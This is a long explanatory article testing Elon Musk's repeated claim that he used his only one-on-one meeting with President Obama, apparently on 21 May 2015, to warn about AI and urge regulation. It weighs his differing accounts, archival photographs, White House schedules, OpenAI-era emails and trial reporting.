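# Elon Musk's claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to warn about AI

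## What Musk has said about the meeting, 2018 to 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said several times that he once met alone with Barack Obama while Obama was president and spent the meeting on the dangers of artificial intelligence rather than his own businesses. He has told the story on a podcast, on Twitter, to his biographer and, in April 2026, under oath. If the story is true, he was concerned about AI years before ChatGPT, when he had no AI company of his own. All of these accounts come from Musk or from people repeating what he said.

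Musk seems to use "one-on-one meeting" to mean a conversation between him and Obama with no other principal taking part, though people disagree about whether a dinner or a factory tour could count. AI regulation means binding government rules or oversight for AI development. A person can warn a president that AI is dangerous without asking for regulation, and Musk's accounts differ on which he did.

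### The tweet of 16 April 2023

Musk gave the best-known version of the claim on Twitter on Sunday 16 April 2023, in reply to the software developer Mckay Wrigley. Wrigley had complained the day before that people could not apply exponential growth to AI. He wrote that a year earlier people would have called anyone who predicted a system as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 a lunatic, and that the next few years were going to hit them "like an asteroid". Musk replied that he had seen it happening "from well before GPT-1", the first model in OpenAI's series, and so had tried for years to warn the public. In "the only one on one meeting I ever had with Obama as President", he wrote, he had used the time "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation."

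The press picked this up within hours and altered it slightly. Fortune's *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) printed the full tweet that afternoon and added that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015, though Musk had given no date. Two days later PJ Media's *Elon Musk Pleads for AI Regulation in Tucker Carlson Interview* (2023) repeated the added sentence word for word, so readers of either outlet would naturally take the dinner to be the meeting. The Daily Wire's *'I Tried To Warn The Public For Years'* shortened the description to Musk's "only meeting" with Obama and had Musk warning the president as well as encouraging regulation, whereas in the tweet he had warned the public. Dropping "one on one" is the bigger change, because any other encounter between the men would refute the shortened claim but not Musk's own.

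Musk's famous sentence comes from Twitter, though many people place it in his interview with Tucker Carlson, then a host on Fox News. A photograph in the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) shows the two men talking on 13 April, and Fox News (2023) announced the next day that it would air the interview on 17 and 18 April. Musk therefore wrote the tweet after the recording and a day before the first broadcast.

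The tweet and the Carlson interview were easy to confuse because some outlets reported them together. PJ Media quoted the tweet and then said Musk had "doubled down" with Carlson. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips* included the Obama sentence in a report on the interview, though it introduced the sentence with "Musk tweeted Sunday". The Associated Press article on the first part of the interview doesn't mention Obama, and neither does Fox's own report on the second part, *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023). News reports leave things out, so this doesn't prove that Obama never came up in the interview, but anyone quoting the sentence should cite the tweet.

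Musk's comments to Carlson were more general. PYMNTS quoted him as saying he had "for a long time been a strong advocate of AI regulation", and he described an agency that would first seek insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules.

Musk could have repeated the story in two long interviews later that year, but didn't. The CNBC (2023) transcript of his conversation with David Faber on 16 May contains a full account of why he helped to start OpenAI. That account is entirely about Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who Musk said brushed off the danger and called him a "specist" for siding with humans. Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), a transcript from November, does mention Obama, but only as a contrast to the Biden administration. Musk said he had voted for Obama, had queued for six hours to shake his hand, and had "a great relationship"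 with him. When the talk moved to regulation, Musk called himself "the single biggest reason" that governments were acting on AI, but he didn't mention the meeting, which would have been an obvious example. One shouldn't read much into the omission, since people don't recite their best evidence every time they talk, but it does suggest that in 2023 the Obama meeting was not yet a regular part of how Musk explained the founding of OpenAI.

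### The older version: Joe Rogan's podcast, September 2018

Musk had described the meeting four and a half years before the tweet, on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast, in an episode streamed on 7 September 2018, although Mollman wrote that he had "revealed" it in the tweet. When Rogan asked why he sounded fatalistic about AI, Musk replied that he had spent years trying in vain to get people to slow it down and regulate it. Rogan returned to the subject later, and Musk said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, that he had been "warning everyone" he could and had met with Obama "just for one reason".

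Rogan was the one who suggested that the talk was about AI, and Musk said yes. The transcript is muddled here and assigns a stray joke about Hillary Clinton to the wrong speaker, but the meaning of the exchange is clear enough. Rogan asked what Obama had said. "He listened," Musk answered, then turned to his meetings with Congress and with the governors of all 50 states. He said no one had seemed to realize where this was going.

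In 2018 Musk didn't quite say that he had asked Obama for regulation. He went on to say that he had been recommending a government committee that would "gain insight before you do oversight", and only then write rules. He presented this as his advice to officials in general, so a listener can't tell whether Obama heard it. He gave Carlson nearly the same plan in 2023.

The Rogan episode is still the most useful of Musk's own statements because he made it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He had left OpenAI's board that February, but he had not yet sued anyone over OpenAI or founded xAI, his own for-profit AI company, which he started in 2023. So he did not make the story up for a lawsuit, or to claim foresight once AI had become the main subject in technology. He could already have been exaggerating in 2018, though, when he was well known for his warnings about AI and had some interest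 in seeming to have been ignored.

### Isaacson's biography

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, published in September 2023, gave the first version with a date. It places a one-on-one meeting in May 2015, and the Obama Presidential Library, part of the US National Archives, has a record of a visit that month. In Isaacson's account, Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk came away believing that the president would not consider the issue important enough to act on.

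This account of Obama's response is fuller and less flattering than "he listened", but consistent with it. Isaacson relied on Musk for what the two men said to each other, so the biography adds detail but does not independently confirm the conversation.

### The OpenAI trial

The story next came up in federal court in Oakland. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. He also accused Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, of aiding and abetting them, and he sought more than $100 billion in damages. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, after the limitation period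 of two to three years had run out. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the case ended on timing, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Musk's accounts of his motives and of his conversation with Obama were true.

His motives still mattered a good deal during the trial. Musk argued that he had given money, time and his name to protect the public from dangerous AI. OpenAI's lawyers told jurors that he had wanted control of the organization for himself or for Tesla, had left when the others refused, and had sued only once he owned a competitor. Evidence that he was worried about AI in 2015, and had passed up a chance to lobby for his own companies, would support his account over theirs.

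OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk what he knew of the company's safety protocols, and Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). KTVU reported that Savitt then got Musk to agree that xAI carries the same risk.

Obama came up twice on the first day of argument, Tuesday 28 April, first when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo spoke. WIRED's *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*, an edition of Maxwell Zeff's newsletter, reports that Molo told jurors Musk had lobbied governments for rules on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks, including at a 2015 meeting with Obama. Molo said that the government "was not stepping up", so Musk felt obliged to act himself, and that OpenAI was the result.

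Musk then testified that he had met Obama one-on-one in 2015 and, instead of asking for favors for his company, "spent an hour" warning the president about AI, which "no one was really using" at the time. Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* is the source of these quotations, and VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026) also describes a private meeting in 2015 and a personal warning. Neither report has Musk testifying that he asked Obama for regulation. That claim came from Molo, whose statement was argument, not evidence.

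### How the versions compare

| Version | Date given | Length | One-on-one, or the only one? | Warning or regulation? | Obama's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to Rogan, September 2018 | None | None | Not stated; met him "just for one reason" | AI was the subject; no specific request to Obama | "He listened" |
| Musk's tweet, April 2023 | None | None | The only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president | Regulation | None given |
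| Musk to Isaacson, September 2023 | May 2015 | None | One-on-one | Both | Understood, but would not act |
| Molo's opening, April 2026 | 2015 | None | Not stated | Regulation | Government "not stepping up" |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | 2015 | An hour | One-on-one | Warning | None in the reports |

Over eight years, Musk has consistently said that he met Obama and that the subject was AI. No version of his account outright contradicts another, which is some evidence for it, since invented stories often change in their central details.

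Musk added to this account over time. In 2018, he said he met Obama "just for one reason," to warn about AI. By 2023, he was also saying that this was his only one-on-one meeting with Obama and that he didn't bring up Tesla or SpaceX. These later claims don't follow from the first, since he could have gone to talk about AI and still mentioned SpaceX.

Musk's claim that the meeting lasted an hour is the newest detail and deserves the least weight. In the public versions of the story, he first gave it eleven years after the meeting, to a jury he was trying to persuade. The trial also cast doubt on his memory for figures. He had put his donations to OpenAI at $100 million in a 2023 tweet and at about $50 million on CNBC that May. Under oath he accepted $38 million and said of the highest figure, "I was mistaken." The length of the meeting is at least the kind of claim that can be checked against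 a schedule or visitor log.

It is harder to tell from Musk's own statements why he sometimes describes a warning and sometimes a request for regulation, and they aren't enough to settle the question. Perhaps he did both and mentions whichever suits the occasion, such as regulation in a week when he was praising Senate plans to regulate AI, and a warning when he needed jurors to see him as frightened rather than as a lobbyist. Or he may have given a general warning, and later added the request for rules to his account because he was giving that advice to everyone else.

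Musk and the people who doubt him disagree on three questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether the meeting took place and was the only time he and Obama talked alone. The second is whether Musk used it to press for AI regulation, or at least to talk about AI, rather than to promote his companies. The third is how much one conversation in 2015 shows, if he is right about both, about what he wanted then or about his record on AI regulation since.

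## Which meetings between Musk and Obama are on record

Whether the meeting took place is the easiest of the three questions to check, because presidents leave records. Most of the evidence comes from the Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)*, a set of pictures that archivists released in response to a request under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The pictures and news reports together give five dates during Obama's presidency when Musk was with him, or at least at the White House.

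- 15 April 2010: Obama toured SpaceX's rocket processing facility at Cape Canaveral, Florida, with Musk. The library has photographs and video of the tour, and Ingalls (2010), in *Obama Kennedy Space Center Visit*, photographed it for NASA.
- 7 April 2014: Musk visited the White House. The library is the source, and its description gives no purpose for the visit.
- 13 February 2015: Both men had dinner at Spruce, a restaurant in San Francisco, with a dozen or so other people, according to Haute Living's *President Obama, Marc Benioff and Elon Musk Dine At Spruce* (2015).
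- 23 March 2015: Obama invited a group of "scientific leaders" to a private dinner at the White House. The library's pictures of Musk include this dinner.
- 21 May 2015: Musk visited the White House again. The library is the source, and again its description gives no purpose.

The last of these is very probably the meeting Musk has in mind. The visit of 7 April 2014 is the one that could disprove his claim, because it is unclear whom he saw that day.

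### What the library's pictures can show

FOIA Request 22-16594-F was for every photo and video of "the businessman Elon Musk". The archivists found 541 photographs and seven video clips, and all the clips were from the Cape Canaveral tour. The Obama Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 22-16594-F* (2022) lists all the photographs as released in full.

The archivists last edited their description on 1 June 2022, ten months before Musk's tweet and more than a year before Isaacson's biography. Musk's story had no public date then, so the archivists can't have fitted their dates to it. Musk or Isaacson could have taken the month from the release, which would make the agreement between the dates less impressive but wouldn't cast doubt on the visit itself.

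An official photograph is very good evidence that Musk was in a certain place on a certain day, but it can't show what he talked about. It is weaker evidence of who else took part, since it shows only the people in the frame, and a photographer may stay for only a minute or two of a meeting.

The written description is vaguer than the pictures. It names Obama as present at the tour and at the March dinner, but for 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015 it mentions only "Musk's visits to the White House". Strictly read, those words don't show that Obama was present. The distinction matters because Musk has visited the White House without seeing the president. Fortune (2024) reported that visitor logs had him in the West Wing on 13 September 2023, when he met President Biden's technology aides but not Biden.

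The release is also not a full list of contacts. The Obama Presidential Library calls it "selective, not necessarily all-inclusive" and, a few lines later, "systematic", which looks like standard wording that nobody reconciled. Better evidence of a gap is that the description omits the dinner at Spruce, which certainly happened. The request also covered only pictures. The library holds White House emails and records from the Worker and Visitor Entry System, which logged people coming into the complex, but this release includes none of them.

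The archivists also misdated the Cape Canaveral tour in their label for the video clips, which gives 10 April 2010, while their own summary gives 15 April. The caption to Ingalls's picture supports the summary and gives the day as a Thursday, which 15 April was. This error doesn't discredit the rest of the archive, but it makes a second source desirable for any date that matters.

### Why the meeting was probably on 21 May 2015

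Musk testified that the meeting was in 2015. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from the biography, places it in May. The day comes from the library's description, which lists only one visit by Musk that month. Isaacson writes that Musk "reached out" to Obama, who agreed to see him alone. That describes an appointment, which fits a White House visit better than either of the two dinners that spring.

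A July 2023 Forbes article by Matt Novak is a second source for the date. It describes a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office and a photograph of Obama holding the 18–24 May 2015 issue of Bloomberg Businessweek. The magazine dates the photograph independently of an archivist's label. Obama can't have held that issue in April 2014, or at the dinners in February and March. He could have picked up an old copy some weeks later, but the library's description lists no later visit by Musk, and 21 May falls within the week on the cover.

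Novak's article supports the date better than it supports the description "one-on-one". He wrote it three months after Musk's tweet and could have taken the phrase from the tweet. If he based it on the photographs instead, it is independent evidence, but only of who appears in them.

Musk's name isn't on the president's public schedule for the day, which lists meetings with President Beji Caid Essebsi of Tunisia at 11:25 and the Cabinet at 2:05 (White House, 2015). The omission is only weak evidence against Musk's story. The schedule did include some meetings closed to the press, such as one with the defense secretary two days earlier, so a private meeting with Musk could have been listed. But the schedule wasn't complete. For the evening at Spruce, it listed only a dinner with "friends and staff", according to CBS News' *Night On The Town*, although Musk was certainly there.

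The schedule also left time for a meeting. Reporters were to gather at noon for the end of the session with Essebsi, and nothing is listed for Obama after the Cabinet meeting. The hour-long meeting Musk described in court would have fit most easily in the late afternoon. The schedule neither confirms nor rules out a meeting of that length.

Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, seems to have accepted that there was a meeting, though he challenged Musk's account of what it was about. Axios reported that he asked Musk during cross-examination whether anyone else had ever claimed that "your meeting with President Obama" was about AI safety.

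Musk was almost certainly at the White House on 21 May 2015, and he very probably met Obama there. The meeting was likely one-on-one, but the evidence for that is weaker, mainly Musk's own word and Novak's description.

### The dinner at Spruce was not the meeting

Fortune (2023) and PJ Media paired Musk's tweet with the wrong occasion, the February dinner. The Daily Wire also cited both Spruce and the Cape Canaveral tour, contradicting its own opening line about an "only meeting".

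The meeting at Spruce was a group dinner. A spokesperson for the restaurant's owners told Haute Living that 14 guests attended and stayed for two and a half hours. Someone had reserved a private room for Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the staff did not know that his guest would be the president. Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff* described the group as "about a dozen big names from the tech industry".

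These reports don't give the full guest list. Besides Musk and Benioff, they name only Valerie Jarrett, Obama's senior adviser, as being at the restaurant. Another diner saw her walk in just ahead of Obama. The times fit the restaurant's account. KTVU's *Obama makes unannounced San Francisco restaurant stop after Democratic fundraiser* reports that the motorcade arrived around 7 p.m., and CBS News reports that Obama was back at his hotel shortly before 10.

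The press coverage shows how a dinner with 14 guests came to look like a dinner between two people. The CBS report, from the local station KPIX, named no guest except Musk, and its headline was about Obama dining with him. Three days after the dinner, The Washington Times (2015), citing KPIX, called Musk the president's "dinner companion" and did not mention Benioff or the others. Fortune's sentence eight years later, that Obama "had dinner with Musk", was true, but it was bound to mislead next to a tweet about a one-on-one meeting.

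The two men may have spoken privately at some point in the evening, but this was a party in a room booked for someone else, and it doesn't match what Musk has said. He told Joe Rogan in 2018 that he had met Obama "just for one reason", which would be an unlikely way to describe attending Benioff's dinner. The White House dinner of 23 March doesn't fit either, because Obama hosted it for a group of scientific leaders.

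### What happened on 7 April 2014

The visit of 7 April 2014 is harder to dismiss. The White House (2014) schedule for that Monday had Obama receiving his daily intelligence briefing at 10:00 and then visiting a high school in Bladensburg, Maryland, where he announced the winners of a competition to redesign high school education. He was to meet the leaders of the Veterans of Foreign Wars in the Oval Office at 2:00 and attend the swearing-in of a new head of the Small Business Administration at 3:25. Musk isn't on the schedule, and none of the listed events looks like one he would have been invited to.

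As on the day in May 2015, the schedule has gaps. It lists no engagement for Obama between his 11:35 speech at the school and the 2:00 meeting, or after the swearing-in. Musk might have met him in one of those gaps, alone or in a group. He might equally have come to see officials and never met Obama, as in 2023, when he saw officials but not Biden. The schedule and the library's description are compatible with all of these possibilities.

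The photographs could narrow this down. They are open to all researchers, and if the ones from that day show Obama, they may also show anyone else who was at the meeting. An entry in the visitor records would also help, though perhaps only to a limited extent. In the 2023 case, the logs showed that Musk was in the West Wing on a particular day, but Fortune relied on a White House official for what he discussed there.

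If Musk did see Obama alone that day, he was wrong to call the later meeting his only one. If he used the 2014 meeting to talk about Tesla or SpaceX, that would also greatly weaken his point about 2015, even if everything he says about 2015 is true.

### Testing "only" and "one-on-one"

In the tweet, Musk claimed only one "one on one meeting" with Obama "as President". Group events don't contradict that claim, and neither do meetings before January 2009 or after January 2017. The two dinners are therefore consistent with it.

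The 2010 tour is a borderline case. Obama and Musk walked through the building together while a NASA photographer and a White House videographer recorded them. Most people wouldn't call that a meeting. If it counts as a one-on-one meeting, Musk is wrong about "only", and he could hardly say that he kept SpaceX out of it, since he was showing the president around a SpaceX facility. The tour can't have been the meeting about AI, because Isaacson traces Musk's worry about AI to a conversation with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom he met in 2012.

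The claim would be false if Musk and Obama also met alone on another day of the presidency, and 7 April 2014 is the obvious date to check. It would also be false if someone else, such as another executive or a cabinet secretary, took a full part in the meeting of 21 May 2015, because then no one-on-one meeting would be on record.

If aides sat in on the May meeting, the claim would be true only in the narrow sense officials often use, in which a meeting is one-on-one if each side has a single principal (the person the meeting is for), even with staff taking notes. Most readers of the tweet would have pictured two people alone in a room. If Musk and Obama also spoke privately at one of the dinners, the May meeting would be their "only" one-on-one meeting only if "meeting" means an appointment made in advance.

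The claim is plainly true only if Musk and Obama talked alone on 21 May 2015, Musk saw only officials or a larger group on 7 April 2014, and the two had no other private meeting. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the library's release is incomplete and Fortune mentions "multiple trips" to the White House under Obama and Trump without giving dates or a number. If the visitor records for all eight years of Obama's presidency showed no other private meeting, that would be strong evidence for "only", though the records wouldn't cover meetings held elsewhere.

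## Whether the meeting was about AI regulation

When William Savitt cross-examined Musk on 29 April 2026, he questioned what Musk and Obama had talked about, not whether they had met. Musk had already told the jury why he went, according to Axios: "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." Savitt asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. He also asked whether there were any press reports or White House statements about it, according to *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026), a post in The Verge's live coverage of the trial.

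Neither of these reports gives Musk's reply. Katie Baker, who was in the courtroom for The Ringer (2026), comes closest. She writes that in an exchange about a 2015 visit to the Oval Office, Musk said he had educated the president about AI safety, so he seems to have repeated his claim. None of the three reports mentions him naming a witness or a document. A reporter would probably have noticed if he had, since Savitt was asking for one, but only the official transcript could confirm that he didn't.

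Musk's memory on the stand was not a reliable indication of what evidence exists. Savitt also asked whether he had ever posted on Twitter about AI regulation, and Musk said he didn't know off the top of his head. He had posted about it, most famously in his tweet about meeting Obama. If he forgot that tweet, he could also have forgotten any aide who sat in on the meeting.

### How strong the doubters' case is

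Savitt was right that every account of the conversation originates with Musk. Molo described it to the jury as Musk's lawyer, and Isaacson's biography quotes only Musk on what was said, so it isn't independent corroboration.

Neither Obama nor any of his aides appears to have said publicly what the meeting was about. Their silence since April 2023, when Musk's tweet was widely reported, is weak evidence for his account, because anyone in the White House who remembered Musk asking for help with rockets or electric cars could have said so. But few people would have known, and former officials don't usually bother to correct a businessman's stories about their old boss.

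The lack of press reports from 2015 is even weaker evidence. The meeting wasn't on the president's public schedule, so reporters had no reason to ask about it and the White House had no reason to issue a statement. The press was therefore no more likely to report on the meeting if it was about AI than if it was about SpaceX.

Musk might also have wanted to discuss SpaceX's certification to launch military satellites. The US Air Force granted it on 26 May 2015, five days after his White House visit, which opened a market that a single rival had controlled for years. The pending decision gave Musk an obvious reason to lobby, although it may already have been safe, leaving him nothing to ask for. There is no evidence that the certification came up, and the reports of the cross-examination don't mention Savitt suggesting this or any other subject. Savitt argued that Musk couldn't prove his story,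 which doesn't show that it was false.

### The regulation letter and Altman's email of 25 May

According to the complaint in his lawsuit, Musk and Sam Altman drafted an open letter to the US government on AI regulation in March 2015, two months before the visit. This is the best evidence for Musk's claim. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups, and OpenAI didn't exist yet.

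A complaint is one party's version of events, so on its own it would add little to Musk's word. But in an email to Musk that June, Altman mentioned "the regulation letter" without explaining what it was, so both men must have known about it. Altman wrote this privately, almost nine years before Musk sued him, and had no reason to help Musk build a case. The email independently corroborates the letter, but not the meeting.

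Altman had also mentioned regulation in an earlier email, sent on 25 May, four days after Musk's White House visit. The text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of messages from the court case and OpenAI's posts. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. He ended by writing, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation."

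Musk answered two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation."

Altman made the promise, so it is only indirect evidence of what Musk thought. He was trying to interest Musk in a project and seems to have assumed that Musk would want it to support regulation. The word "obviously" suggests that they had already agreed on this. Together, the email and the letter are good evidence that Musk was thinking about AI regulation in the spring of 2015 and thought the federal government should hear about it, but they don't show that he brought it up with Obama.

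Still, Musk probably mentioned AI. He testified that in those years he talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it a "buzzkill". Isaacson describes him raising the dangers "almost obsessively" in late-night conversations with Larry Page, and hosting a series of dinners on AI safety before he approached Obama. He had also recently helped to draft a letter to the government on the subject. This evidence doesn't depend on his memory of the meeting, but it gives less support to the claim that he asked for regulation, and almost none to the claim that he didn't bring up Tesla or SpaceX.

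### Why the emails don't mention Obama

The 2015 emails in the compilation don't mention the meeting with Obama. By Musk's account, he had just urged the president to regulate AI and had come away thinking that nothing would happen. Four days after the meeting, Altman, who was drafting a letter to the government with him, wrote to him about AI and promised to support regulation. One might expect Musk to mention the meeting in his reply on 25 May.

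This is limited evidence. Musk's emails in this collection are often only a few words long, and in this one he suggested that he and Altman talk instead. He may have told Altman about the meeting by phone, or before Altman wrote. The collection is also far from complete, since it contains only what the two sides filed in court and what OpenAI chose to publish.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for an old email about the meeting, but The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) doesn't include one among the 2015 emails it summarizes from the first exhibits. There may be no such email, or the hearsay rule may have kept it out of evidence. That rule makes it hard for a party to use his own past statements as evidence, though there are exceptions.

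The emails fit less well with the lesson Molo drew from the meeting, that Musk turned to OpenAI because the government "was not stepping up". Altman proposed the lab in the email of 25 May, and gave Google as the reason. Musk gave his own reason in April 2016, when the office of a New York Times columnist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his fears about AI. He replied that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed, "not controlled by any one company or person". He didn't mention the government. Musk may well have been disappointed by Obama too, but the recurring worry in these emails is Google and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014.

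### The exchange of 24 June 2015

The most awkward document for Musk is his email exchange with Sam Altman on 24 June 2015, almost five weeks after the White House visit. OpenAI's critics and supporters have mostly read it as a plan for the company. Altman proposed a lab that would build "the first general AI", starting with seven to ten people, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. He also asked whether Musk would do more than help govern the lab, perhaps by visiting the team once a month.

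At the end, Altman said he thought they should hold the regulation letter until the lab was under way. He could then release it himself, with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He told Musk he was "happy to leave you off as a signatory" and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

Altman probably meant a letter that had already been drafted, although The Verge interpreted him as saying that the new lab would write one. He referred to "the regulation letter" and spoke of simply releasing it, which fits the complaint's account of a draft from March.

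To doubters, the exchange shows how little regulation mattered to Musk when he had something else to gain. A month after he says he urged the president to regulate AI, he agreed to keep his name off a letter asking the government for much the same thing, and to delay the letter until he and Altman had their own lab. Someone who thought regulation was urgent would have wanted the letter sent quickly and with Musk's signature, which was probably the most valuable one it could have had.

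Musk's defenders can say that the delay was a tactic to make the letter more effective. Altman argued that a call for rules would carry more weight coming from people who were building AI, and that others would then join in. If Isaacson's account is right, Musk had also just concluded that Obama wouldn't act, so a second appeal to the same administration might have seemed pointless. He had already warned about AI in public by then, so leaving his name off the letter wouldn't have hidden his views.

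It isn't clear whose idea it was to leave Musk off. "I'm happy to" sounds like an answer to a request, but Altman may only have been offering. Musk may have been left off because he wanted to keep his part in the lab quiet. The Verge describes an email from that November in which he tells Altman he must "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", which would come "as a shocker to many". But in the same June email, Altman asked him to support the lab publicly to help with recruiting, and Musk also agreed to that.

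Both readings rely heavily on three words, "Agree on all". Musk was answering a long email that was mainly about how to set up the lab, and his reply doesn't show that he thought hard about the last paragraph. The exchange is fair evidence that by late June he put the lab ahead of the letter. It is weak evidence about what he told Obama in May, because he could have asked for regulation, failed to get it and moved on.

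The compilation's emails from the rest of that year don't mention the letter again, but they do include plans for safeguards that the lab would run itself. In October, according to The Verge, Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent for any technology that might endanger humanity. The drafts he and Musk exchanged in December for the opening of OpenAI's public announcement don't mention regulation either.

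### What the Obama administration did about AI

Musk told Isaacson that Obama "got it" but wasn't going to do anything about it. Musk's claim that Obama wouldn't act can be compared with what the administration did, because it set out its views on AI in October 2016, seventeen months after the visit.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a White House committee on technology, came out that month. The committee had asked for public comments and reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. For products that use AI, such as self-driving cars and drones, the committee preferred to start from existing safety rules and adapt them where necessary. But it wanted officials to track progress in AI and report on it to senior members of the administration, which is a little like the "insight"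 stage of the plan Musk described to Joe Rogan.

The committee agreed with the private-sector experts who thought that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, "should have little impact on current policy", because the government ought to do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for distant risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed.

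Obama said much the same in a conversation that WIRED published that October, with its editor Scott Dadich and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. He thought government should use a light touch while a technology was new, invest heavily in research, and become more involved as the technology matured. He distinguished specialized AI, which was already in use, from general AI, and said he had told his national security team not to worry too much yet about machines taking over the world. He was more concerned about hostile groups using AI to break into important systems. When Ito said that general AI would first need a dozen or more breakthroughs, Obama joked that someone should stay close to the power cord.

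Musk was therefore right that the administration didn't regulate AI in the way he wanted, but it is less clear that Obama "got it". By late 2016 Obama could describe the worry, but he thought it was remote, while Musk thought it was urgent. Musk's testimony may be closer to the truth than what he told Isaacson, because it roughly matches how the White House saw AI in 2016. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he said that when he tried to warn Obama, AI "was not good enough to seem scary smart".

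None of this is strong evidence about the meeting. By the time Musk told Isaacson that Obama wouldn't act, everyone already knew that he hadn't. The report and the interview would probably have looked the same if Musk had spent the hour talking about rockets, or had never gone. Strict federal regulation of AI in 2016 would have been hard to reconcile with Musk's story. The report and the interview are consistent with it, but they are also consistent with most other accounts of the meeting.

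### Records that could settle the question

A president's staff usually prepare a briefing memo before he meets an outside visitor. A memo for the 21 May 2015 meeting would probably list the meeting's purpose, the expected attendees and what Obama might want to say. If the stated purpose was artificial intelligence, that would answer most of Savitt's question. If it was commercial spaceflight, Musk's story would be much harder to believe, though he could still have changed the subject to AI.

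Scheduling emails might be almost as useful, because whoever asked for the meeting would normally have had to give a reason. An aide's notes on the conversation would be better than either, since they could show what Musk said and whether he asked for rules or only gave a warning. Obama could also say what he remembers. His memoir *A Promised Land* doesn't help, because it ends in 2011.

The Obama Presidential Library should hold any White House papers that survive, and anyone can request them under FOIA. The photographs were released that way, but a briefing memo may take longer. The Presidential Records Act lets a former president restrict access to confidential advice from his staff for up to twelve years after he leaves office, in Obama's case until January 2029.

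Musk may not need to wait that long. If he asked for the meeting, as Isaacson reports, he or someone who worked for him probably sent the White House a message. If he still has that message, he could publish it.

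## What the story shows about Musk as an early advocate of AI regulation

Musk tells the Obama story as evidence that he saw the danger of AI early, asked for regulation when he met the president, and cared more about this than about selling cars or rockets. One conversation in 2015 couldn't show all of that, even if it went exactly as he says. But Musk has talked about AI in public since 2014, so anyone can check most of these claims without relying on the meeting.

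Musk was an early advocate of AI regulation, and he asked for it repeatedly, at least until 2024. The evidence that he put it ahead of his companies is much weaker. The Obama story would add the most support to this second claim, if someone could confirm it.

### How early he was

Isaacson's biography describes how Musk came to worry about AI. Demis Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory after meeting Musk in 2012, and Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided Hassabis might be right, and soon put $5 million into DeepMind to watch what it was doing. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, so this account probably doesn't depend on Musk alone.

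Musk's public warnings began two years later, on 3 August 2014, when he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a tweet that Silicon UK (2023) reprinted. He called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He added that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. People quote the remark about existential threat far more often, but the one about oversight shows him favoring regulation in public seven months before his White House visit in May 2015.

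In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. He also joined other technologists that year in calling for a ban on killer robots (Ghose, *Elon Musk*, 2017). OpenAI didn't publish GPT-1 until June 2018, so his claim to have been worried "from well before GPT-1" is true.

Others worried about AI before Musk did. He got the idea from Hassabis and recommended Bostrom's writing to his followers, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was giving similar warnings. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had written about machines that design better machines. Musk was early for the head of a large company, and he reached many people who would never have read Bostrom.

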